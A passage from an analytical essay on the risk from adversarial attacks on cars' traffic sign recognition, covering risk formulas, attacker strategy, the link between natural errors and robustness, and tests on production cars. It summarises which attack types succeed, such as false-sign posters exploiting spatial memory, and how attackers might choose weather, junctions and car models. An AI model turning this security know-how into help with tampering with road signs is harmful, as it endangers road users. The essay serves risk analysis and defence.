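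harm from attacks = Σ A_w × s_w × g_w

Multiplying the averages of s and g over all weather can understate the harm, because s and g may be high at the same time. Suppose that fog is present in a tenth of encounters, that s is 10% in clear weather and 60% in fog, and that g is 1% in clear weather and 10% in fog. The average s is then 15% and the average g is 1.9%, which multiply to a harm of 0.29% per attacked encounter. The correct average is 0.69%, and the harm in fog alone is 6%.

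*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success exceeds some threshold. A more patient attacker succeeds more often, so an analyst can't state the probability that an attack succeeds without knowing how long the attacker will wait. In the fog example, a sign left altered for 1,000 encounters in all weathers causes 6.9 crashes or injuries if nobody repairs it. An attacker who alters it only in fog causes 6 in 100 encounters. Waiting for fog slightly reduces the total harm, but it removes nine tenths of the encounters in which someone might notice the alteration.

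Some attacks suit this kind of timing better than a sticker does. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks on sign recognition that use a light projector, a laser or a shadow. An attacker can switch a projector on for one car and then off again, leaving nothing on the sign, but has to be nearby with the equipment at the right moment.

Bad conditions can also work against the attacker. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports outdoor tests of DiffSign, an appearing attack, in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The attack was less effective at night, perhaps because the false sign was hard to see. Darkness is more likely to help a hiding attack, which needs the camera to miss a real sign.

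Winter weather may also help disguise an attack. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) describes putting obvious patches of imitation snow at chosen places on a sign. People can still read the sign, and in winter they have little reason to be suspicious of the snow. The attack in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) imitates ordinary damage. Its examples include speed limit signs on which the false damage persists in simulated fog, snow and blur. Such disguises may let an altered sign stay up longer, which would increase A without changing g.

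### Choosing the target

An attacker who targets one person may put that person in serious danger while hardly changing the fleet's total, so a fleet average can't show the danger. Suppose a driver passes 10,000 signs a year. At the invented rates of 1% for misreadings and one in a million for harm per misreading, natural misreadings give that driver a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash or injury each year. A single encounter with an attacked sign, with s and g both at 10%, gives the driver a 1 in 100 chance, the same as a hundred years of natural misreadings.

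An altered sign is difficult to aim at one person, though, because other cars pass it too and one of them may well crash first. Loosening a wheel nut on the target's car would be more direct. The attacker can reduce the problem by choosing a quiet road near the target's home, but less crossing traffic also means a lower g.

Many attackers may not want a crash. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists possible motives for attacks on vehicles in general, such as insurance fraud, a reputation as a hacker and getting through traffic faster by turning the lights green. Someone might also manipulate speed limits so that a driver is fined. Another attacker might want to embarrass the operator of a driverless taxi service, and a false stop sign that leaves several taxis standing in the road could make the news without injuring anyone. None of these outcomes counts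 in g unless somebody is hurt, so an equation based on crashes and injuries leaves out some of the targets that attackers may prefer.

An attacker who designs the alteration for one car model's software may get a higher s on that model, but only that model's encounters count fully in A. An alteration with an s of 50% on a model that makes up a tenth of the traffic causes as many misreadings as one with an s of 5% on every car. The results of attacks on production cars have varied widely between models, so an attacker who doesn't test the intended target may find that s is zero.

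### Opponents who react to defences

The term A × s × g resembles a formula that US security officials used to set priorities after the attacks of 11 September 2001:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Risk can be calculated as the product of threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the harm that follows). The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces this kind of calculation to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. The council considered the department's models for natural hazards near the state of the art, but concluded that the product is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism.

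The council objected first that the factors depend on each other, as s and g do in the fog example. Analysts can in principle handle this with conditional probabilities. Its second objection was that a choice that changes one factor can alter the others, and this feedback is harder to handle. Even flood models contain some feedback, since a higher flood wall encourages people to build behind it, but a terrorist, unlike a river, can deliberately respond to better protection by choosing another target. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, likewise distinguish chance hazards from opponents who observe weaknesses and adapt their plans.

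Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, adds that the formula can't show how best to divide a budget for defence. He recommends that the defender first predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then pick the defence that leaves the least harm after that response.

In this invented example, a car that misses the stop sign has a 10% chance of a crash at junction X and an 8% chance at junction Y. The town can afford to protect one junction thoroughly, for example by cutting back hedges and slowing the crossing traffic, or to do some of this work at both. The last two columns compare one natural misreading at each junction with a single attack that makes a car miss the sign at whichever junction is more dangerous.

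| Protection | Crash chance at X | Crash chance at Y | Expected crashes, one natural misreading at each | Expected crashes, one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| All at X | 1% | 8% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Shared | 5% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Without protection, the attacker chooses X. Fully protecting X reduces the harm only from 0.10 to 0.08, because the attacker moves to Y. An analyst who assumed the attack would stay at X would expect the harm to fall to 0.01. Splitting the protection between X and Y halves the harm. Natural misreadings don't move in response to protection, so protecting X alone works slightly better against them than splitting it. The best use of the money therefore depends on whether the town is more worried about natural misreadings or attacks.

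The attacker in the table knows both crash chances and sees what the town has done. Brown and Cox show that the attacker's knowledge can matter even if the defender's estimates are sound. In their example, an attack on one of two port cities has a 60% chance of success and an attack on the other 30%. A successful attack on an unprotected city kills a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which would save 900,000 of them if that city is attacked, or protect both lightly, which would save 800,000 whichever city is attacked. On these figures, the attacker should choose the city with the 60% chance, so the defender protects only that one.

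Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on the easier city would work. There is a 40% chance that it would fail, in which case the attacker tries the other city. Heavily protecting the easier city saves 540,000 lives on average, while lightly protecting both saves 576,000 because it also helps when the attacker switches. On the road, the equivalent test could be as simple as renting the right model of car and driving it past an altered sign. The maker's estimate of s may be accurate on average but wrong for the attackers who go ahead, since they are the ones whose test worked.

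An estimate of which attack is most likely can become wrong because the attacker knows it. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker who knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may not work. The attacker therefore chooses the third, whatever it is. A highway authority that published a ranking of its most vulnerable stop signs could have the same problem, but only if an attacker read the ranking.

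### Estimating what an attacker will do

The two-stage method assumes that the attacker makes the most damaging choice. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) proposed a less pessimistic approach called adversarial risk analysis. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), they wanted to address weaknesses in both conventional risk analysis, which can't represent an opponent's strategy, and game theory, which usually assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs.

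The defender looks at the problem from the attacker's side and assigns probabilities to whatever is uncertain. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, distinguish uncertainty about the outcome of an attack, about the attacker's goals, beliefs and resources, and about how the attacker makes decisions. A computer can then generate many imaginary attackers with different goals and beliefs, work out what each would do, and count the results. The counts give π(a | d), the probability of action a if the defender chooses defence d. The best defence is the one with the lowest expected loss:

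best d = argmin over d of Σ π(a | d) × L(d, a)

where L(d, a) is the loss if the attacker takes action a against defence d, and the sum runs over the attacker's possible actions.

For the two junctions, let m be the probability that an attacker who finds X protected moves to Y. The others attack X anyway, perhaps because they have a grudge against someone who drives through it. Full protection of X then leaves a crash chance of

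(1 − m) × 1% + m × 8%

while shared protection leaves 5%. Protecting only X is better as long as m is below about 57%. If 300 of 1,000 imaginary attackers would move, the crash chance is 3.1% and the town should concentrate on X. Displacement matters only as much as attackers are willing and able to move.

The method could also cover both sides of the dispute over misread signs, natural errors and deliberate attacks. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) includes unintentional and deliberate threats in a single analysis, and lets analysts test whether the best set of defences remains best when the assumptions change. The method requires more modelling than standard ones. For road signs, somebody would have to estimate what vandals want and know from little data.

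Specialists disagree about whether such estimates are worth making. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended the use of probabilities while accepting that terrorists adapt to defences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't account for what terrorists know without knowing it themselves. They preferred to list every attack probability the evidence allows and choose the defence with the smallest maximum loss. For the junctions, this means shared protection if m could be anything from 0 to 1.

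Banks and colleagues object that planning for the most damaging response leads to expensive protection, and that opponents are often "not so ruthless or so calculating". Their point seems stronger for road signs than for terrorism. A person who puts stickers on a stop sign may be bored or looking for attention, and may never have compared one junction with another. The loss from misjudging such a person is also smaller than from misjudging a terrorist, so a town could reasonably accept a rough guess at m where a port city would not.

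### What keeps g down

Even a well-chosen sign may not give the attacker a g of 10%. The driver crossing the junction can brake or swerve, and at a junction where every road has a stop sign, the crossing traffic should also be stopping. A map can lower g too. If the car's map contains the stop sign and makes the car stop in 95% of the cases where the camera misses the sign, g at the blind junction falls from 10% to 0.5%, and the 100 attacked misreadings add 0.5 crashes or injuries to the natural total instead of 10.

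An attacker can look for signs that aren't on the car's map, because the car depends more heavily on its camera to read them. Vassilev and colleagues mention the temporary stop signs at construction sites and on school buses. Workers or a bus driver are usually near these signs, though, which makes it harder to tamper with them unnoticed.

Better information doesn't always lead to more attacks, either. If the attacker in the two-city example can test both plans in advance, they have a 28% chance of learning that neither will work. Brown and Cox assume that the attacker then gives up, so the probability of an attack falls from 100% to 72%. Someone who tests an altered sign and sees the car stop every time may lose interest too. Without a test, the attacker has to guess both s and g, and the sign that looks most dangerous to a person at the roadside may be one that the car handles well.

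The strongest objection is that an attacker doesn't need an adversarial sticker to choose the time, place and target. Someone with a bag can also pick the blind junction and the foggy evening. The high value of g is therefore a reason to worry about deliberate acts in general. It supports protecting dangerous junctions and making cars respond to crossing traffic more than it supports training software to resist one kind of pattern.

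A subtle alteration may last longer, as Gilmer and colleagues conceded. If people can still read the sign, they will keep stopping at it, and perhaps nobody will call the highway authority until a car that relies on its camera has driven through without stopping.

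## Whether a low natural error rate predicts resistance to attack

In Thatcham's test, the BMW handled changes of speed limit better than the MG. If a low natural misreading rate p reliably meant a low attack success rate s, this result would also show that the BMW is harder to attack, and one test would cover both risks.

A system's natural error rate and its resistance to attack are probably connected, since the same software makes both kinds of error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) concludes that, in image classifiers, errors in random noise and errors caused by tiny deliberate changes are largely the same phenomenon. But the paper's formula also implies that a classifier can become far more reliable in noise while becoming only slightly harder to attack.

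### The distance to the nearest error

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which give the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. The image can therefore be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The points that a classifier gets wrong form its error set, and the distance from an image to the nearest point in that set is the size of the smallest change that causes a misreading.

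Ford and colleagues compare this distance with the effect of Gaussian noise, which shifts every number by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Suppose that someone makes many noisy copies of one correctly read image, and the classifier gets a share μ of them wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance d from the original image to the nearest error is

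d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. It is negative when μ is less than one half, so d is positive.

Only the component of the noise perpendicular to a flat boundary can move the image across it. That component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so it exceeds d with probability Φ(−d/σ). Setting this probability equal to μ and solving for d gives the formula.

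The number of dimensions doesn't affect d, but it does affect the total length of the noise, which is typically σ × √150,528, or about 388σ.

| Error rate in noise (μ) | Distance to the nearest error (d) | Typical noise length divided by d |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 303 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 167 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72σ | 104 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 82 |

When the error rate falls ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the boundary only about doubles. A deliberate change can still cause an error when it is 82 times shorter than random noise that almost never causes one. Random noise spreads over all the dimensions, so very little of it points at the boundary. An attacker who knows the right direction can put the whole change in that direction.

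Ford and colleagues give a more extreme example for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below one in 10¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 units away. People can hardly see changes smaller than 5 units. No road test could establish an error rate that low.

### Where the formula holds and where it fails

The boundary of a real neural network isn't flat, so the researchers tested how well the formula works on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network had an error rate of 1%. They then searched for the nearest error they could find. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction.

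The predicted and measured distances agreed less closely for some individual errors. The network labeled noisy copies of one panda picture as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When the researchers accepted any wrong label, they found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle error. Counting only one kind of error can therefore miss a much closer error of another kind.

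Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that doesn't assume a flat boundary. It concerns the distance from a noisy copy of the image, not the original, to the nearest error. For any classifier with an error rate of μ in the noise, the median distance is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), and only a flat boundary is certain to reach that maximum. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had found a related bound for a simple artificial dataset.

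By the theorem, a high error rate in noise means that at least half of the noisy copies have an error nearby. A low rate does not prove that errors are far away, because it only raises the upper limit on their distance, and they may be much closer.

The training experiments also support a common source. Networks trained on noisy images became moderately harder to attack, and adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, reduced errors on images with random noise. The researchers also examined several published defences that others had already shown to be ineffective. None improved accuracy in noise, so a noise test might have revealed their weakness earlier.

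The connection did not hold in other cases. Adversarial training made a network for reading handwritten digits more resistant to small changes, but the network got only 78.2% of digits right in Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes but doesn't help with larger ones. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy in one type of noise from 62.8% to 81.8% but lowered it in simulated fog from 90.4% to 72.7%. A car maker that used this defence might make some attacks harder but cause more natural misreadings in fog.

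Even the natural error rate can depend on incidental details of the test, such as how the images are stored. One ImageNet network classified 57% of very noisy pictures correctly when the researchers added the noise in the computer's memory, but only 10% on the published version of the same test, which stores the pictures as compressed JPEG files. People find it hard to tell the two versions apart.

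Applying the formula to cars raises two further problems. The rate μ comes from many noisy copies of one image, while p comes from many different signs, each of which the car usually passes once. A car can have a low p because most signs are clean and well lit, even if a little noise would cause errors at many of them. The formula also measures a change by its total size over the whole image, whether or not anyone could make that change on a street. A sticker has to make a large change in a small area. The distance d therefore doesn't predict s for stickers, but it does show why a large improvement in ordinary reliability may not improve security by a similar amount.

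### Damage chosen to cause errors

Street signs suffer more from dirt, rust, fading and things that stick to them than from Gaussian noise. Several researchers have designed attacks that look like these ordinary problems. For example, *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies digital imitations of shadows, patches of light and obstructions.

In an early version, *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (Etim, 2024) added digital images of maple, oak and poplar leaves to photographs of five American signs and searched for placements that would make a small classifier misread them. It found such placements for 10 of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf. The merge sign was the most vulnerable, since with any of the leaves the classifier misread it as a pedestrian crossing sign with about 97% confidence. Only the maple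 leaf worked on the stop sign, and no leaf worked on the yield sign.

Leaves land on signs naturally, so each successful placement is also a possible natural misreading. But Etim gives the result of only one placement for each combination, which doesn't show how often a leaf that landed at random would cause an error. The search also included leaf patches that covered up to half of the sign, much more than a typical stray leaf. All the leaves were digital, so the results don't show how a real leaf would affect sign recognition through a car's camera.

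*Adversarial Wear and Tear*, the work on imitation damage by researchers at SeoulTech and Kyung Hee University, is more extensive. The team trained an image generator on 4,529 pictures of damaged and undamaged signs, then searched the damage it could produce for examples that a classifier would misread. They tested the attack on two image sets, Hybrid (604 images of 14 types of sign) and GTSRB-HQ (309 images of 10 types). Against three common classifiers, it succeeded on between 83.8% and 99.7% of the images. According to Awan (2026), in *SeoulTech develops AI framework to assess vision-system robustness*, the researchers later extended the tests to eight classifier designs, and the attack nearly always succeeded on the smaller ones.

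The team also asked 32 people to rate how natural the signs looked from 1 to 5. Real signs averaged 4.17, signs with generated damage 3.66, and signs attacked with artificial shadows 1.66. People apparently saw some difference between the generated damage and reality, but found the damage fairly believable. The researchers then printed a 50 speed limit sign with and without the damage and photographed it indoors and outdoors. The damage still misled the classifier in the photographs they show, but they give no success rate for this test.

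The high success rates don't by themselves show that harmful damage is rare. In the same study, a baseline classifier misread 9.9% of signs with real damage. Suppose that each randomly chosen kind of damage has an independent probability p of causing an error. Someone who tries k kinds on the same sign will find at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of an error from random damage (p) | At least one error in 30 tries | At least one error in 450 tries |
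|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 36% |

The team's search could make up to 450 attempts per sign. At a natural error rate near 10%, random attempts would usually have succeeded with far fewer, though attempts aren't independent because some signs are harder to misread than others. A low natural rate protects against someone who tries damage at random, but it may protect much less against a guided search, which uses the result of each attempt to choose the next. The search could also make the damage more severe until it worked, so some of its successes may have required more damage than ordinary wear causes.

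### Similar accuracy, different resistance

The SeoulTech study also allows a direct comparison of natural error rates and resistance to attack. The researchers trained classifiers in the ordinary way, retrained them with generated damage on half of the training images, and tested both versions on ordinary images and under attack.

| Test set and training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Average attempts per successful attack |
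|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, ordinary | 96.5% | 4.6% | 167 |
| Hybrid, with generated damage | 98.0% | 50.7% | 377 |
| GTSRB-HQ, ordinary | 99.6% | 1.3% | 32 |
| GTSRB-HQ, with generated damage | 99.6% | 36.4% | 389 |

The two GTSRB-HQ classifiers each misread only about one of the 309 ordinary images, so their error rates gave no reason to prefer either. Under attack, however, one was right 1.3% of the time and the other 36.4%. Of the classifiers with ordinary training, the GTSRB-HQ one was more accurate than the Hybrid one but easier to fool. This comparison is weaker because the two datasets contain different signs.

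Another kind of defence tries to remove the attack from the image before classification. In a separate test on GTSRB-HQ, the most effective defence of this kind raised accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 48.5%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 99.7% to 86.4%. Across all these defences, greater resistance to attack sometimes came with fewer natural errors, sometimes with the same number and sometimes with many more. The classifiers were small and worked on cropped pictures of signs, though an attack has also fooled a production car with a perfect record on clean signs.

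These results are consistent with Ford and colleagues' explanation of why natural and deliberate errors often have a common source. Adding generated damage on Hybrid reduced both kinds of error, as a common source would suggest. People who want car makers to concentrate on natural errors can therefore fairly say that some of this work will also make attacks harder, but a low natural error rate doesn't show that a car resists attacks.

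A high natural error rate is more informative than a low one, because a car that often misreads signs with random damage is unlikely to cope with damage chosen to fool it. But we can't tell from Thatcham's scores which of the cars it tested is easier to attack, because the scores depend on maps as well as cameras.

### Using a search to test safety

Engineers can use the same kind of search to find dangerous natural errors before drivers meet them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested this idea in simulation on a racing car and a human figure that had to stay standing. Their search covered only conditions that could occur in ordinary operation, such as different track shapes. Like the test set attack, it relied on errors the system already made.

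A well-trained system fails too rarely for its failures to guide a search for others. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict which conditions were dangerous, using records from earlier stages of training, when the system failed more often. They drew many ordinary conditions at random and ran the system on the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until it failed.

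| | Random tests per failure (median) | Tests per failure with the search (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing figure | 110,000 | 33 |

Here the failures really were rare, and the search found them quickly. Random testing was also a poor way to compare systems. Uesato and colleagues tested 50 versions of the standing figure, and 36 never failed during random tests, even though those 36 weren't equally reliable. The search exposed weak versions quickly, and the version chosen using it was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

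A tester who deliberately chooses difficult conditions will see far too many failures, but can correct for this when estimating the natural rate:

estimated natural rate = (1/n) × Σ cₜ × r(xₜ) / q(xₜ)

Here n is the number of tests, cₜ is 1 if test t ends in a failure and 0 otherwise, r(xₜ) is how often its conditions occur in ordinary driving, and q(xₜ) is how often the tester chooses them. The fraction gives less weight to failures in conditions that the tester chooses more often than they occur in ordinary driving.

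Suppose that one sign in 10,000 has a kind of rust that always makes a car misread it, and that the car reads all other signs correctly. A random test of 1,000 signs has only about a 10% chance of including a rusty one. A tester who makes half of the 1,000 signs rusty sees about 500 failures. Each failure is weighted by the normal share of rusty signs divided by their share in the test, which is 1/10,000 ÷ 1/2, or 1/5,000. The estimated error rate is then 500 × 1/5,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000, which is correct.

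Uesato and colleagues needed 750 tests to estimate the racing car's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 11,000. But the method depends on the earlier versions failing in similar ways to the final one. If the second network underestimates the risk of some dangerous conditions, the tester will rarely choose them, and the estimated failure rate may be too low.

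For road signs, the tester would also need r, the frequency of each kind of damage on real roads. The SeoulTech generator can produce believable images of rust, but they don't show how common that rust is. To estimate the risk from attacks, an analyst would have to replace r with how often attackers choose each kind of damage, which no road survey can measure.

Engineers can train on the failures without knowing either frequency. The baseline classifier's error rate on signs with real damage fell from 9.9% to 4.6% when the SeoulTech team added generated damage to its training images. Adding standard digital distortions such as blur reduced the rate only to 6.6%. The generated damage was both more realistic than these distortions and harder for the classifier, so the improvement may come more from the realism than from the search.

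## Why an error must last for the whole approach

The SeoulTech team attacked classifiers that classified one picture of a sign at a time, but a car takes many pictures as it approaches a sign. At 30 mph it covers 50 metres in just under four seconds, long enough for a camera with 20 frames a second to take about 75. The software may read the sign correctly in some frames and wrongly in others. An attack that works in half of the frames can fail almost every time or succeed almost every time, depending on how the car combines the readings.

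### Attacks seen from a moving car

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that altered signs pose little danger because a moving camera sees them from many distances and angles. They altered pictures of stop signs so that YOLO, an object detector, would miss them. They printed the pictures on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, where the prints look about as large as a real sign a few metres away. At 0.5 metres, the most effective attack cut the detection rate from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 27% of the prints altered by the same attack and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack no longer worked.

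The fine details of the pattern had probably blurred with distance. A coarser pattern, designed to fool a sign classifier, worked better at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. Each pattern therefore worked best at one distance and lost much of its effect at others.

The researchers also made larger prints of altered signs, though still smaller than a real sign. They attached these to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely made a mistake. In one run it mistook an altered sign for a sports ball, but only in two frames, which the researchers attributed to ordinary detection error. They concluded that a car could recognise such signs by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

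These experiments were a weak test of what an attacker could do. The detector found only 30% of the unaltered stop signs in the original photographs, and nobody had designed the patterns to work at several distances. Lu and colleagues admitted that their method wasted effort on parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs. They left open whether someone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

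Eykholt's team adapted its sticker attack, RP2, to object detectors in 2018. Two more attacks followed, SIB in 2019 and FTE in 2022. In all three, the attacker searches for a pattern that works on signs of many sizes, and so at many distances. For posters of false signs, the designers of SIB put one pattern inside another, the inner one for short distances and the outer one for long distances. The original papers report success rates of 63.5% for RP2, 60.5% for SIB and 98.8% for FTE on detectors that the attackers knew. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and measured 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% under the same conditions. Changing distance alone therefore doesn't defeat an attack on a known detector. But these rates are averages over frames, and the designers had not tried to fool an unfamiliar car throughout an approach.

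### Attacks on four production cars

Wang and colleagues tested the three attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they call C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both. The researchers ran the tests with stop signs and 25 mph signs in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, the maximum allowed there.

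The makers don't disclose how their software works, so the researchers relied on transfer, the success of an attack designed on one model against a different, unseen one. They made two versions of each of three attacks, one designed on YOLO v5 and the other on Faster R-CNN, a slower but generally more accurate detector. They tried all six on the five sign functions of the four cars and ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

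All the cars read the unaltered signs correctly in every run. The table counts the versions that hid the altered sign.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Stop sign, C1 | Stop sign, C2 | 25 mph sign, C2 to C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 never succeeded. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest by far and had fooled a production car of an unnamed model, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest, but in one version it completely defeated C2's stop sign function.

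The average of 6.67% therefore describes none of the cars. In this test, the success rate s was 100% for C2 approaching the right sticker and zero for the other three cars. Low transfer also limits how many different models one altered sign can fool.

Three runs leave a lot of uncertainty about each combination. If an attack succeeds with probability s, it fails three times in a row with probability (1 − s)³. This stays above 5% until s reaches about 63%, so a combination that failed every time could still succeed more than half the time. The two attacks that always succeeded could have a true success rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues think more runs would have given the same results, because the car processes many images of the sign in each run and the outcome never varied. They also explain that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least 10 hours, during which the sunlight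 would have changed too much.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high. They tested four car models but named five to keep the cars anonymous, and the 33.2% includes all sales of all five brands. They also assume that one model represents every car its maker sells.

### How spatial memory works

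Wang and colleagues think the attacks probably did so much worse than expected partly because some cars keep responding to a sign after it is out of view. They parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one to three seconds, and hid the sign again. After 20 to 60 seconds they drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did. C2, for example, kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the spot.

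The researchers infer that these three cars have spatial memory, meaning that they store a detected sign's type and position until they have passed it. Many driving systems track objects from frame to frame, but they typically drop an object that has been out of sight for about three seconds, whereas the cars on the roof kept the sign in memory for a minute.

A hiding attack on such a car has to work all the way along the approach, because a single successful detection puts the sign into memory. An appearing attack needs to work only once. To put numbers on this, the researchers divide the approach into segments, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. If the car first has a chance to detect the sign at distance d, drives at speed v and needs a time t to store it, the number of segments is

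m = d / (v × t)

Let fⱼ be the probability that the attack works in segment j. If the segments are independent, the probabilities of success over the whole approach are

hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

The second formula subtracts from 1 the probability that the attack fails in every segment. If the two kinds of attack have the same success rate in each segment, appearing attacks succeed at least as often as hiding attacks, since an attack that works in every segment also works in at least one.

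With a success rate of 50% in each of five segments, a hiding attack succeeds in 3.1% of approaches and an appearing attack in 96.9%. The usual measure, the average over frames, would be 50% for both. The gap can be wider when success depends on distance. Suppose an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. Its average is again 50%, but it never hides a sign from a car with spatial memory and always makes a false one appear.

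Speed also matters, because a faster car has less time to detect the sign. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 50 metres and needs one second to store it, and an attack hides the sign in 90% of one-second segments. At 30 mph there are 3.7 segments, and the attack succeeds in 68% of approaches. At 5 mph there are 22, and it succeeds in 9%. By this calculation, the slow rooftop tests made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on an ordinary road. The size of the difference is uncertain because successive views of the same sticker are unlikely to be independent.

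Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to attacks they had printed and filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Hiding attack | Known detector, average over frames | Known detector, whole approach | Unseen detectors, average over frames | Unseen detectors, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
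| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 and FTE score higher over the whole approach on unseen detectors than on the ones they were designed for, probably because each had one distance range at which it nearly always failed on the known detector. One such gap is enough to make a hiding attack fail over the whole approach, however well it works at other distances. FTE, for instance, hid the sign from the known detector in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

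The average for unseen detectors is 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% on real cars than the original papers' 51.6%. The researchers take this as support for their explanation, but spatial memory can't fully explain the result. C1 resisted every attack without it, and C2's stop sign recognition, which has spatial memory, was the only function that any attack defeated. The detectors in these cars may differ too much from YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN for most patterns to transfer. Maps can't have helped, because no map contains temporary signs on a car park roof. They might help on a public road, so a permanent stop sign could be harder to hide.

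When an attack makes a car read one sign as another, such as a stop sign as a speed limit, the effect of the car's memory depends on a design choice that nobody outside the companies knows. If the car keeps the first sign it stored, the attack has to work while the car is still far from the sign. If a later detection replaces an earlier one, the speed limit the car stores depends on what it detects in the last segment before the sign.

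### False signs on production cars

If spatial memory works as described, making a production car accept a false sign should be much easier than hiding a real one from it. For SIB, an attack that exists in both forms, the formulas give success rates of 87.6% for appearing and 45.1% for hiding on a known detector. On unseen detectors, the rates are 64.2% and 12.4%. Average success over frames, however, is higher for hiding than for appearing.

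A later test on real cars fits this prediction. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, which shares two authors with the rooftop study, reports a 97% success rate for DiffSign on cars from two leading brands, with both stop signs and speed limits. DiffSign uses an image generator to make posters that detectors take for signs but people take for graffiti or advertising. On one unseen detector, YOLO v4, the false stop sign worked in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames beyond 25 metres, and the close frames would be enough for a car with spatial memory.

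The same reasoning applies at night, when the false stop sign worked in 47.8% of frames. The researchers expect memory to raise this to 100% for a whole approach. If an approach had five independent segments, each with a 47.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 96%.

Memory accounts for only part of the difference between 97% and 6.67%. DiffSign also transfers better than older attacks. In a digital comparison on eight detectors, it succeeded 82.7% of the time on average, against 17.0% for SIB's false stop sign. The two studies also tested different attacks under different conditions, and the two sets of cars may not overlap. But the results show that a low success rate for hiding real signs is a poor guide to the success rate for false signs. A car that brakes for a stop sign on a poster has no crossing traffic to hit, so g may be lower, but s can be close to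 1 even on a car the attacker has never seen.

### What memory does to natural errors

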